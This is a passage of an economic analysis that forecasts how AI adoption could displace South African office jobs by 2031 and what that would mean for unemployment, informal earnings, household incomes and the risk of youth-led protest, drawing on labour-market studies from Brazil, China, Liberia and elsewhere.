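Botswana is an unusually close comparison for South Africa because the two belong to the same customs union, so Botswana had to accept South Africa's tariff cuts. *Trade Liberalization and Labor Market Adjustment in Botswana* finds that more people there worked for informal firms or for themselves, and that working hours fell. The evidence on unemployment was mixed. The same tariff cuts seem to have reduced employment in South Africa, while people in Botswana adjusted more through the kind of work they did and the hours they could get. Forecasters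 should therefore be wary of applying Brazil's 41% to South Africa.

### Choosing a low and a high absorption rate

Two rough calculations suggest a figure well below 41% for South Africa. In 1991, about 42% of adults in the average Brazilian region worked informally, compared with 12.8% of South African adults today. If the informal sector can absorb people in proportion to its size, 41% in Brazil corresponds to about 13% in South Africa.

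The other calculation uses the South African job seekers whom Banerjee and colleagues followed. In six months, 9.3% of those searching moved into informal work, while about half of the people already in informal work left it. Out of 100 people who are either searching or working informally, the two flows balance when 16 work informally, because about 8 of the other 84 enter informal work in six months and 8 of the 16 leave. This ignores people who found formal jobs or gave up, and the data are more than twenty years old. But the result is similar to that of the first calculation, so the running example uses 15% as the low rate.

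The high rate is 40%, which was Brazil's result five years after the last tariff cut. Brazil's later result of nearly 100% is too high for a forecast that ends in 2031, because displaced workers there took much longer to settle into informal work. The later result might be relevant to a forecast that ends in 2045.

### Why office workers may fare differently

All these studies concern shocks that began in factories, whereas AI mainly displaces people in offices. South African clerks usually have a school-leaving certificate, so of the workers in the table they most resemble the Brazilian high-school graduates. Ponczek and Ulyssea found no increase in informal employment among those graduates, even where enforcement was weak, and only a marginally significant rise of about 1 point in self-employment. But Dix-Carneiro and Kovak report similar results at different levels of education. They counted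 the self-employed as informal workers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The Brazilian graduates also lost little work, because the shock mainly hit other people. Their experience is therefore poor evidence of how graduates would cope with a shock that mainly hit them.

A former sewing machinist can take in sewing, and a welder can mend gates. Insurance claims processing isn't a service people sell from a stall, so a clerk who starts a business will usually have to learn a different trade. However, she is more likely to have savings or redundancy pay and to live in a city with plenty of passing customers. A laid-off factory worker in a declining town had neither, and his neighbours had lost their wages at the same time.

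The clerk may also avoid unemployment by taking a job below her qualifications. If a graduate dismissed by a bank becomes a supermarket cashier, a school-leaver who would have got that job stays unemployed. Graduates' low unemployment rate might then barely change while youth unemployment rises. A forecaster who looked only at former office workers would miss much of the harm from AI.

Absorption into informal work is probably lowest for people who never get a first job. A 20-year-old whom no call centre hires has no redundancy pay to buy stock with and knows little about running a business. She is also less likely than a dismissed clerk to be counted among the people AI has affected. There may be many like her, because employers can cut office jobs by not replacing people who leave. This is a reason to give the low absorption rate more weight.

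### The completed running example

If informal work absorbs 15% of the 5 lost and missing jobs per 1,000 adults, 0.75 people end up in informal work and 4.25 have no work. If it absorbs 40%, 2 people end up in informal work and 3 have none. The example assumes that 60% of those without work search for a job, 30% want one but do not look, and 10% no longer want one. The 60% and 30% shares roughly match today's ratio of 200 job seekers to 108 people who are counted only in the expanded unemployment rate.

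| Per 1,000 adults in 2031 | Baseline | Low absorption (15%) | High absorption (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal jobs | 268 | 263 | 263 |
| Informal jobs | 128 | 128.8 | 130 |
| Searching for work | 200 | 202.6 | 201.8 |
| Counted only in the expanded rate | 108 | 109.3 | 108.9 |
| Neither working nor wanting work | 296 | 296.4 | 296.3 |
| Official unemployment rate | 33.6% | 34.1% | 33.9% |
| Expanded unemployment rate | 43.8% | 44.3% | 44.2% |
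| Average informal earnings (baseline = 100) | 100 | 99.4 | 98.5 |

In the low case, about 180,000 more South Africans are without work than in the baseline, and 32,000 more work informally. In the high case, about 127,000 more are without work and about 85,000 more work informally.

Five years of AI add only about half a percentage point to the official unemployment rate, which rose by 0.9 points in the second quarter of 2026 alone (IT-Online, 2026). If everyone left without work in the low case stopped looking for a job, the official rate would be 33.8%. The expanded rate is a little more informative, but the effect on it is still smaller than the error we could easily make in guessing the baseline.

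The size of the job loss matters more than the absorption rate. If adoption and labour saved were both at the top of their ranges, and the unfavourable export case and the high factory estimate also held, the country would have about 14 fewer formal jobs per 1,000 adults, rather than 5 fewer. With low absorption, official unemployment would then be 35.0% and expanded unemployment 45.3%.

Absorption makes the most difference to informal earnings. The table assumes that customers spend the same total amount on informal goods and services however many people sell them:

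Average informal earnings = 100 × 128 ÷ (128 + new informal workers)

A trader who clears 3,000 rand a month (an invented figure) would lose about 17 rand with low absorption and 46 rand with high absorption. The calculation assumes that everything newcomers earn is taken from existing traders' income, so high absorption improves the unemployment rate largely by dividing the same income among more sellers.

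Brazil's results up to 2000 support this assumption fairly well. Informal work had grown by about 5% in the hard-hit regions and informal earnings had fallen by 4.3%, so earnings fell by about 0.85% for each 1% increase in informal workers. But Brazil's later recovery suggests that the loss might be temporary. In the model of Montes-Rojas and colleagues, informal pay even rises, because cheaper AI increases everyone's income. That could happen in South Africa if firms pass their savings on to poor customers, but it is less likely if the savings mostly become profits or payments to AI companies abroad.

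### Households that live on one formal wage

Averages also hide how unevenly the loss falls. Only 396 of every 1,000 adults work, so for each adult with a job there are about 1.5 without one, as well as children. Labour provides around 70% of South African household income, according to a 2010 estimate cited in *Trade and Local Labour Markets in SA* (Lepelle, 2017).

Suppose a clerk in Durban takes home 7,000 rand a month, and her household of five receives another 3,000 from her mother's pension and child grants. The amounts are invented, but they match the 70% share.

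| The clerk's situation | Household income per month | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her job | 10,000 rand | 2,000 rand |
| Loses it and clears 2,000 rand from a stall | 5,000 rand | 1,000 rand |
| Loses it and finds no work | 3,000 rand | 600 rand |

In the middle row, the clerk has moved into informal work and still counts as employed, but her family lives on half as much as before. Unemployment insurance may delay the drop in income for some months, but it doesn't help a household whose daughter would have got the clerk's job when the clerk retired. That household stays at 600 rand a head, and no survey will record a loss because its income never fell.

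In the central case, AI displaces roughly 170,000 jobs. If each job provided the only wage in a household of five, 850,000 people would lose their main source of income, and the government would lose the tax on those wages. The true number will be lower, since some households have a second wage and some of the jobs will be cut when the people holding them retire. Office workers may be more likely than others to live with another earner, though they may also be supporting relatives who live elsewhere.

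A formal wage often pays for other people's job searches. If the Durban clerk was giving two unemployed brothers the taxi fare to look for work, then when she is dismissed, she starts searching and they stop because they can no longer afford the trip. The official number of unemployed people therefore falls by one, even though the household has lost its only wage.

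## Testing the forecast against job data and allowing for faster AI

Forecasters can learn before 2031 whether their estimates are going wrong, but the unemployment rate will be little help. Diarra (2026), in *South Africa Unemployment Hits 33.7% in Third Quarter*, puts the expected rate for that quarter at 32.5%. That forecast was 1.2 points too low, an error more than twice the half point that the running example attributes to five years of AI.

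Job totals are just as noisy. Formal-sector employment rose by 268,000 in the same quarter, while unregistered businesses lost 98,000 workers and private households lost 68,000, according to Xinhua's *South Africa's unemployment rate edges up to 33.7 pct in Q3 2026* (2026). This is the opposite of the central forecast, in which formal jobs fall and informal work grows, but such a large swing in three months probably reflects hiring cycles and survey error more than a lasting trend. Finance also gained jobs, but that may not mean office work grew, because Stats SA's finance category includes security and cleaning companies.

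A better test compares jobs that AI can easily replace with jobs that it can't.

### Job advertisements in 84 economies

*Who Takes the Hit?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a background paper for the World Bank, makes the broadest comparison of this kind. According to AMRO (2026), it uses 555 million online job advertisements from 84 economies, posted between early 2021 and mid-2025. It ranks occupations by how easily AI could substitute for workers, and compares the top half with the bottom half before and after ChatGPT's release.

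They also held each occupation's overall exposure to AI constant, so the comparison is between workers such as a translator and a lawyer. AI can do many of the tasks in both jobs, but clients may find one easier to replace than the other. They further adjusted for differences in how much rising interest rates hurt each occupation.

In high-income countries, advertisements for the more replaceable half of occupations fell by 5.8% relative to the other half. For example, if each half started with 1,000 advertisements, the less replaceable half might now have 955 and the more replaceable half 900. The gap widened over time. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025) found the same pattern in the United States, where the relative fall grew from 6% in the first year to 18% in the third. The relative fall was 40% in administrative support and 20% for jobs that required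 little experience.

In the other 42 economies, the effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant, which does not show that it was zero. An average can hide large falls in a few places, such as the 20% fall the World Bank found for the most replaceable office jobs in South Asia. Among countries with similar incomes, displacement was larger where people used AI more, had more schooling, spoke better English and traded more digital services. South African offices use English widely, and the country has an export industry built on it, so the small average effect is less reassuring for Cape Town than for many cities of similar income.

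Online advertisements also leave out much of the labour market. Stallholders and households rarely post vacancies on a website, and many small firms hire through relatives or a notice in the window. In the running example, 128 of the 396 jobs are informal. Advertisements do not record dismissals either. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that its data do not fully represent low- and middle-income countries. The advertisement data end in mid-2025, so they cannot show the effects of the AI agents that employers began using later.

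Holding exposure constant has a cost too. If AI reduces hiring of translators and lawyers equally, the comparison finds no effect.

The World Bank found that the industries most exposed to AI in developing countries have gained a larger share of jobs. Its data include people who never answered an online advertisement, but cover 2012 to 2023, so ChatGPT existed for only the last year or so. Much of the shift probably reflects people leaving farms. The finding is more useful for choosing a baseline than for testing the forecast, since it suggests that office industries were already growing before ChatGPT.

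### Graduates in China, vacancies in South Africa

China is a useful case because it is a middle-income country where people use AI a great deal. Hu, Liu and colleagues, in *Generative artificial intelligence causes displacement for white-collar workers*, used more than a million advertisements from the recruitment site Zhaopin. They scored broad occupations from 0.09 for household and community services to 0.88 for finance, audit and tax, and estimated:

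Advertisements relative to August 2022 = constant + b × exposure + industry output + error

| Period | b |
|---|---|
| November 2022 to February 2023 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| March to June 2023 | −0.073 (not significant) |
| July to October 2023 | −0.217 |
| Late 2023 to February 2024 | −0.214 |

Customer service has a score of 0.79 and warehousing 0.31, a difference of 0.48. From July 2023, advertisements for customer service jobs were therefore lower, relative to warehousing, by about 10% of their August 2022 level (0.48 × 0.217).

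The size of this effect is uncertain. Starting from September instead of August 2022 reduces the average b from −0.131 to −0.085, while a different statistical method more than doubles it. The timing is also slightly early, because Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, opened its chatbot to the general public only at the end of August 2023, and employers would have needed time to reorganize around it. Hu and colleagues checked that their result held without education and car manufacturing, where government policy had changed hiring, but they kept property sales, an exposed occupation (0.72), during a property slump.

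The pattern of losses is more informative. Hu and colleagues found that losses were concentrated in entry-level, well-paid and high-education jobs, and in larger, richer cities. In Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), the economist Zhang Dandan similarly says that employers are hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff. Zhang works at the same school of Peking University as two of the study's authors, so her view is not fully independent evidence.

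Job advertisements in South Africa have fallen at every level of exposure to AI. The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, divides occupations into four groups.

| Occupations by AI exposure | Advertisements in 2024 | Advertisements in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter | 524,000 | 314,000 | −40% |
| Second quarter | 201,000 | 131,000 | −35% |
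| Third quarter | 67,000 | 47,000 | −30% |
| Least exposed quarter | 43,000 | 28,000 | −35% |

PwC attributes the decline to the wider economy. That is fair for the longer trend, because the most and least exposed groups both had about 70% as many advertisements in 2025 as in 2021. But the last year looks a little worse for exposed jobs. Advertisements in the other three groups combined fell by 34%, so the most exposed group lost nearly 10% relative to them, which is more than the average effect in high-income countries. However, this is only one year of data, and PwC's measure does not separate jobs that AI replaces from jobs it assists.

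PwC's more hopeful finding is that the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 1.8% to 3%. The share rose because employers advertised far fewer other jobs. The number of advertisements asking for AI skills rose only from 15,600 to 16,000.

### Other reasons for weak hiring

The effects of high **interest rates** can be mistaken for those of AI because high rates hit banks, property firms and technology companies hardest, and these employ many workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. South Africa's Reserve Bank raised its main rate from 3.5% in 2021 to 8.25% in 2023 and began cutting it only in September 2024. Job advertisements kept falling in 2025, after the cuts had begun, so high rates can explain that year's drop only if employers reacted slowly.

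Weak growth hurts young applicants first, with or without AI. South African factory output was flat in September 2026, according to Diarra. In the United States, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the mix of jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed, and that people from exposed jobs did not make up a growing share of the unemployed. It noted that losses among early-career workers could come from AI or from a weakening labour market. Classifying the unemployed by the exposure of their previous jobs would work poorly in South Africa, because 89 of the 200 job seekers in the running example are new entrants, many of whom have no previous job.

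**Power cuts** stop a workshop more easily than a bank with a generator, so they make office jobs exposed to AI look relatively secure. When the cuts end, workshops recover and the exposed jobs appear to decline by comparison. South Africa's power cuts were worst in 2023 and eased greatly in 2024, so some of the relative fall in exposed jobs could be a recovery elsewhere. The cuts cannot explain why total job advertisements peaked in 2023 and then fell.

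If the comparison starts at the peak of the pandemic boom, the boom's reversal looks like displacement by AI. A single month can matter a lot, as the Chinese estimates show. Starting from 2019, or from an average of several years, reduces the problem.

Comparing clerks with other staff in the same industry and province addresses several of these difficulties at once. If a bank in Gauteng stops hiring clerks but still hires security guards and electricians, high interest rates are unlikely to be the reason.

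### Early signs of harm

Clerical vacancies will fall well before the number of clerks does, so a forecaster needs to know how large a fall the forecast implies. Suppose an office has 100 clerks and 15 leave each year. In the central forecast, about 4 of the 24 automation-prone jobs disappear by 2031, or roughly 3.5% a year, so the office hires 11 or 12 people a year instead of 15. Since the forecast implies that hiring will fall by nearly a quarter, a fall of that size would be no reason to change it.

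With a lasting fall of 40%, the American figure for administrative support, the office would hire 9 people and shrink by 6% each year. Over five years, that would remove about 6.4 of the 24 jobs.

| Indicator | Comparison | What the central forecast implies | Change that should prompt revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and computing graduates in formal work a year after finishing | Nursing and engineering graduates | A small relative fall | A relative fall of 5 percentage points |
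| Advertisements for clerks | Advertisements for drivers, guards and electricians | A relative fall of up to 25% | A relative fall of 40% |
| Clerks' average weekly hours | Other employees' hours | No clear change | A relative fall of one hour |
| Average informal earnings, after inflation | The year before | A total fall of 0.6% to 1.5% by 2031 | A fall of 5% |

The thresholds are judgements, and each should hold for four quarters to remove seasonal swings and some of the survey error. The hours threshold, one hour in a 40-hour week, is equivalent to losing 2.5% of clerical work without any dismissals. A 5% fall in informal earnings would require nearly 7 new informal workers per 1,000 adults if customers' spending stayed the same, compared with at most 2 in the forecast. Such a fall could also mean that customers had less to spend. If clerical job advertisements have kept pace with other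 job advertisements by the end of 2028, the displacement estimate is probably too high and should be lowered.

A simple calculation shows how far to revise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI is displacing office workers much faster than expected. She thinks a 40% fall in clerical advertisements has a 60% chance of happening in that case and a 10% chance otherwise. If the fall happens, the probability becomes:

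(0.25 × 0.60) ÷ (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 67%

If banking has also slumped, a 40% fall might have a 30% chance of happening even without fast displacement. The probability of fast displacement then rises only to 40%.

### What AI may be able to do by 2035

All the exposure figures in the running example come from scores that describe AI at the start of 2025. The World Bank has modelled how exposure could grow in low- and middle-income countries.

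| Case | Assumption | Share of employment exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Current scores | About a sixth |
| Moderate progress, 2035 | Each year, 2.5% of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed | 25% |
| Moderate progress with a shift to skilled services, 2035 | The mix of jobs also moves towards that of rich countries | Just over 30% |
| Advanced progress, 2035 | Each year, 10% become exposed, including routine manual work | More than 50% |

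The World Bank considers moderate progress the most likely. Its advanced case depends on breakthroughs in AI for machines that do physical work. That case matters most for poorer countries, because most of their jobs are physical.

In the Bank's main adoption scenario, use grows more than tenfold by 2035, and in a faster one it grows nearly twentyfold. Because advanced progress raises exposure only about fourfold, the Bank concludes that adoption will matter more than technical progress. That conclusion depends heavily on the starting points, since a number that starts near zero can easily multiply by 20. The faster scenario assumes that adoption rises in a straight line to 95% of the population by 2055, which implies that only about 2% use ChatGPT today and about a third will in 2035.

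Technical progress could also be far less gradual than in any of these scenarios. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, even though machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job. These answers are too unstable to support a precise date. They also predate three years of rapid progress, and some forecasters now expect AI to match top experts before 2030, so a forecast for 2031 has to include that possibility.

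### Whether cheap labour stays an advantage

Faster AI could also reduce the value of labour, the main thing that poorer countries have to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that labour-saving progress can leave countries with plentiful labour worse off in absolute terms. These countries grew by exporting labour-intensive goods and services. If machines can do the same work, those exports sell for less, and the gains go to the owners of the technology, who mostly live in rich countries.

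An American company deciding where to handle its customer queries shows the mechanism. Suppose a batch of queries takes 100 hours, and an hour costs $26 in the United States and $6 in South Africa. Moving the work saves $2,000 in wages. Managing it from a distance costs an extra $500, so the company gains $1,500. If AI then cuts the work to 20 hours in either country, moving it saves only $400 in wages and the company loses $100. South African workers are as cheap as before, but the company no longer needs enough of their time to make the distance worthwhile. (All of these amounts are invented.)

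The argument assumes that AI replaces more work than it creates. The falling share of advertisements for replaceable jobs supports this. So does a European study cited by the World Bank, in which workers' share of regional income fell by 0.6% to 1.6% with each doubling of AI innovation. But wages can still rise if total income grows enough to offset workers' smaller share.

It also assumes that the costs of distance stay the same. AI translation and automated customs paperwork could reduce them, and the World Trade Organization estimates that AI could increase world trade by 34% to 37% by 2040. In the example, the company would gain $200 by moving the work if the extra cost fell from $500 to $200.

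The kind of work that cheap labour does also matters. The World Bank counts Ethiopia and Viet Nam among the countries whose export jobs are least exposed to AI, because those jobs are mostly in farming and manufacturing. The argument already applies to call centres, but it will apply to sewing only when robots become cheap enough.

Evidence on whether low wages still protect workers is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that job advertisements held up better in Chinese cities with lower wages, but those cities are also poorer, and their employers may have been slower to adopt AI. In the World Bank's most optimistic projection for the 2020s, AI raises annual growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. Poorer countries would then gain less than rich ones but would not lose outright. However, the projection starts from productivity, and a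 loss of export customers could reduce the gain.

Korinek and Stiglitz's argument is therefore most convincing for exported office work, which employs few South Africans. If a country hopes to create many more of these jobs, the argument is a good reason to leave that growth out of the baseline forecast.

### Slow, fast and near-complete automation of office work

The running example can now cover a wider range. In the slow case, exposure stays at its 2025 level, and the odds of adoption double every four years instead of every two. AI saves 25% of the labour in local offices and 20% of the labour per foreign query. Demand for exports grows by 10%, and AI does not reduce the number of factory jobs.

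The faster cases need an estimate of how many people do office work of any kind, including managers and professionals whose jobs the 2025 scores do not treat as automation-prone. The example assumes 80 per 1,000 adults, or about one job in five. At the start, 24 of these jobs are automation-prone and 56 are not. In the fast case, 10% of the jobs still not automation-prone become so each year, the same rate as in the World Bank's advanced scenario, which adds 23 jobs after five years. The fast case also uses the unfavourable estimate for exports and the high one for factories.

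In the near-complete case, AI can do nearly all the work in all 80 jobs. The offset falls to 10%, because AI would also do most of the new office tasks. Foreign demand grows by half, but each query needs about 85% less labour.

| Per 1,000 adults in 2031 | Slow | Central | Fast | Near-complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation-prone jobs serving local customers | 22 | 22 | 45 | 78 |
| Adoption | 28% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
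| Labour saved | 25% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Offset | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Local jobs displaced | 1.2 | 3.3 | 16.2 | 60.0 |
| Export jobs displaced | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Missing factory jobs | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total lost and missing formal jobs** | **1.5** | **5.0** | **20.9** | **64.9** |
| National equivalent | 60,000 | 210,000 | 880,000 | 2.7 million |
| Official unemployment rate (baseline 33.6%) | 33.7% | 34.1% | 35.8% | 40.6% |
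| Expanded unemployment rate (baseline 43.8%) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 46.1% | 51.2% |

The unemployment rates assume that informal work absorbs 15% of the lost and missing jobs. In the fast case, AI displaces about four times as many people as in the central case, and most of the difference comes from office jobs rated as safe in the 2025 scores. A forecaster who varied only adoption and the amount of labour saved would miss this.

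The near-complete case is a stress test. Adoption would reach 95% from 14% in five years only if its odds doubled about every nine months, which seems too fast for many South African employers even if the technology is ready. Reaching 95% by 2035 or 2040 is easier to imagine.

Even then, the official unemployment rate rises by only seven points, because most South African adults do not work in offices. The rate understates the damage, since the country would lose nearly a quarter of its formal jobs, including many of the best-paid ones, and informal traders depend on those wages. If spending on informal goods and services fell by the same proportion while 10 more people per 1,000 tried to sell them, average informal earnings would drop by about 30%. Cheaper services would reduce the harm to people who still had an income. The table also leaves out jobs lost to robots that replace drivers,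 cleaners or farm workers, who outnumber office workers.

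## Judging the risk of political unrest

Predicting unrest from joblessness requires separate evidence, even when the expanded unemployment rate reaches 51%, as in the near-complete case. Ortiz (2026), in *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State*, warns that AI could eliminate millions of jobs and drain the taxes that pay for hospitals, schools and pensions.

For AI job losses to cause unrest, five things have to happen. AI has to take the jobs, and the people affected have to feel wronged. They need some way to organize, and an event that prompts them to act at the same time. The state then has to respond in a way that spreads the trouble instead of ending it. If each had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 17%. This figure covers only unrest caused by AI job losses, and most unrest has other causes.

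"Unrest" covers several kinds of behaviour. In a protest, people gather to make a demand, usually peacefully. In a riot, crowds loot, set fires or attack people. An insurgency is an organized armed campaign against the state. Angry people can also vote the government out. Unemployment may affect each differently.

### From lost jobs to grievance

The first link is still mostly a forecast. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), head of the International Monetary Fund, saw "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, although employers' demand for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by about 10% in Asia and the Pacific.

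The way employers cut jobs affects the second link. If a bank dismisses 300 clerks, they know who dismissed them, and they know one another. If it instead stops replacing clerks who leave, 300 school-leavers miss out on jobs without knowing it. They may be just as angry about being unemployed, but they have no particular reason to blame AI or the bank.

Fear of AI doesn't closely match exposure to it either. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) analysed surveys from Latin America and found that people with less schooling and people on the political left worried most about losing work to AI, although generative AI threatens office workers more than labourers. People who have lost nothing to AI may therefore protest against it, and some who lose their jobs to it may blame something else. In South Africa in May 2008, rioters attacked foreigners, whom many accused of taking jobs, and 62 people died.

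Politicians may also take up the issue before many jobs are lost. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, criticizes earlier research for assuming that political conflict starts only after workers have been harmed. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), protests against AI itself are so far too small to stop its spread, but they could grow if they merge with other grievances.

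### Unemployment and insurgency

Aid agencies often pay for job schemes in war zones on the theory that a man with a job has more to lose by fighting. If so, attacks should rise with unemployment. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2011), in *Do working men rebel?*, tested this in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. They combined household surveys of unemployment with military records of attacks on government and allied forces, including more than 148,000 incidents in Iraq. In simplified form, they estimated:

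Attacks per 1,000 people = β × unemployment rate + area effect + period effect + error

Because of the area effect, β measures whether attacks rose when unemployment rose in the same place. The data covered about 365 Afghan districts in six months of 2008 and 2009, 99 Iraqi districts in three quarters between 2004 and 2007, and 78 Philippine provinces in seven years between 1997 and 2006.

In all three countries β was negative, so higher unemployment went with fewer attacks. The Afghan estimate was only marginally significant, but using all three together, Berman and colleagues could reject a positive link with high confidence. They found no significant relationship between unemployment and insurgent attacks that killed civilians. Without the area effect, which a casual comparison would leave out, Afghan districts with more unemployment appeared to have more attacks.

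They suggest two explanations. Checkpoints and blast walls prevent attacks but also keep people from getting to work and goods from reaching markets. And when people are poorer, the army can buy more tips about insurgents with the same money. Either the barriers or the extra tips would make it harder for insurgents to attack precisely. In crowded areas of Iraq and the Philippines, a larger share of attacks on troops killed civilians when unemployment was higher. This is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

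None of this means that creating jobs causes violence. Suppose an army walls off a district, which prevents 30 attacks and puts 1,000 people out of work. If a few of those people join the insurgents and carry out 5 attacks, joblessness has increased violence, but the district still records higher unemployment and 25 fewer attacks. Berman and colleagues accept that joblessness may have this effect but conclude that other forces overwhelm it.

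An experiment can isolate the effect of employment on individuals. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) studied men in Liberia whom an aid organization considered a high risk to security. Most were former fighters, and many mined or tapped rubber illegally. According to *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, a random draw gave 640 of the 1,123 men a place on a farming course. The course lasted three to four months and included counselling, and graduates were due to receive tools and supplies worth about $125. The whole programme cost about $1,275 per man.

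Fourteen months later, the men with an offer farmed about three hours a week more than the others and spent 18% fewer hours on illegal mining, logging and tapping, but they were no less likely to do some illegal work. By then, a war had broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters were looking for mercenaries. The men with an offer took part in about 20% fewer recruitment activities, such as meetings, and were 40% less likely to say they would fight for $1,000.

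The most useful result came from supply problems that left about a third of the graduates without some of their farming package. They were promised cash later instead. These men cut their illegal work by 32%, compared with 15% for those who got the supplies on time, probably because they did not want to be away when the money came. The programme did not change attitudes to violence or democracy, so it seems to have worked by giving men something to lose rather than by making them less aggrieved.

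The two studies are compatible, since one measures how a job affects individual men and the other measures outcomes for whole districts. But we can't learn much about AI from either. The Liberians had about six years of schooling, already knew how to fight, and were being recruited for a war, whereas a claims clerk who loses his job in Johannesburg has no insurgency to join.

### Educated people with poor prospects

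Protest is a more plausible response for the clerk. *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (Campante and Chor, 2012) argues that the uprisings of 2010 and 2011 came from rapid growth in schooling combined with a shortage of good jobs. Of the 20 countries where average schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010, eight, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, belonged to the Arab League.

Their explanation is again about what people have to lose. Education teaches skills that are useful both at work and in politics, such as public speaking and organizing others. A graduate who spends a week protesting gives up pay or risks dismissal if they have a good job, but gives up little if they don't. Voting takes only about an hour, so the state of the job market should affect it less.

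Campante and Chor studied protest using surveys from 40 countries between 2005 and 2007. Respondents with at least some secondary education scored 0 if they would never attend a lawful demonstration, 1 if they might and 2 if they had. Average scores were higher in countries where schooling had grown quickly, but only where unemployment was also high. The pattern was much less clear for voting.

Grievance mattered too. In a poll in Egypt in April 2011, 28% of respondents said they had taken part in the protests. Of these, 64% gave low living standards or a lack of jobs as their main reason, and 19% gave a lack of democracy. An essay from the Economic Research Forum, which studies Middle Eastern economies, emphasizes disappointed expectations rather than hardship itself. This would explain why a graduate waiting for an office job may be angrier than a poorer farmer.

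The theory is weaker as a forecasting tool. Campante and Chor developed it after the uprisings, and they ask why other countries with the same conditions had none. They attribute this partly to democracy. Outside the Middle East, 13 of the 19 countries with high unemployment and fast-growing schooling changed their leader between 2005 and 2009, often through elections, compared with only two of eight in the Middle East. They also wrote that they would not be shocked by instability in Kazakhstan in the not-too-distant future. Deadly riots broke out there in January 2022, after a rise in fuel prices. The forecast was right about the country but gave no date or probability.

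### What set off the youth protests of 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, young protesters have brought down several governments and forced concessions from others. *Post-GenZ Protest* (Gutheil, Ronoh and Freischlad, 2026) describes the protests in Kenya and Madagascar. *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?* (Dhar, 2026) covers Bangladesh and Nepal, and *The Cockroaches* (Biswas, 2026) covers India. The last two are opinion pieces by writers who sympathize with the protesters.

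| Country | Trigger | Result | Part played by jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2024 | A bill to raise taxes, including on bread and cooking oil | The government withdrew the bill and dismissed the cabinet | Background |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Quotas for government jobs | The prime minister fled after an estimated 1,400 deaths | Direct |
| Nepal, September 2025 | A ban on social media | The prime minister fell within two days; at least 77 protesters died | Background |
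| Morocco, September 2025 | Deaths of women in a public hospital, while the state was paying for football stadiums | The government promised more money for health and education | Background |
| Madagascar, 2025 | Power cuts and water shortages | The president fell and the army took over | Background |
| India, 2026 | A leaked medical entrance exam | The education minister resigned | Close to direct |

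"Background" means that many young people lacked good work but protested over something else. In Morocco, for example, more than a third of the labour force aged 15 to 24 was unemployed. Corruption was a common complaint, and Misra (2026), in *How Gen Z protests have spiralled across the world*, names it and the social media ban as causes of the anger in Nepal.

In India, the protests were more closely connected with jobs. According to Biswas, the movement began as a joke after the chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. It became a mass protest when the medical entrance exam leaked, because about 2.2 million people had competed for 130,000 places, or about 17 people for each place. Dunya News' *How a viral post sparked India's Gen-Z protest* (2026) adds that millions of Indians struggle to find stable, well-paid work despite fast economic growth.

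AI job losses triggered none of these protests. Slower hiring at Indian software companies may have made a place at medical school more valuable, but nobody has shown that it did. AI was more visible as a tool, such as a chatbot that a programmer in Kenya built to answer questions about the tax bill.

Triggers such as a tax bill, a ban or a leaked exam affect a great many people on the same day, and everyone knows that the government is responsible. AI job losses are mostly different, because employers cut office jobs one firm at a time over several years. The most likely exception is a government that replaces its own staff. If South Africa announced that software would take over the work of 20,000 public-sector clerks on one date, the clerks would have a common grievance, an opponent and a date on which to protest.

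AI could also contribute to unrest indirectly, by reducing tax revenue until the government has to raise taxes or cut spending. Suppose each of the 210,000 formal jobs lost or missing in the central case would have brought in 2,000 rand a month in taxes (an invented figure). The state would lose about 5 billion rand a year, or about $300 million at 17 rand to the dollar. That is far less than the $2.7 billion Kenya's bill was meant to raise in a smaller economy. In the fast case the loss would be about $1.2 billion, which could force an unpopular budget.

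Young people organized quickly through social media, and the lack of leaders made their movements hard to suppress but also hard to sustain. Gutheil and colleagues report that the Malagasy movement split after the president fell, and that in Kenya the state repressed some prominent activists and won over others. Young Kenyans have nevertheless kept returning to the streets, and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported plans for memorial protests in at least five towns in June 2026.

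The state's response, the last link, strongly influenced the outcome. Kenya's president dropped the bill and stayed in office. In Bangladesh, killings by the security forces turned a dispute over quotas into an uprising against the prime minister. Madagascar's president lost power when an elite army unit sided with the protesters. A forecast built from unemployment figures cannot account for these decisions, which a few people make under pressure within days.

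### Why findings on robots and European votes transfer poorly

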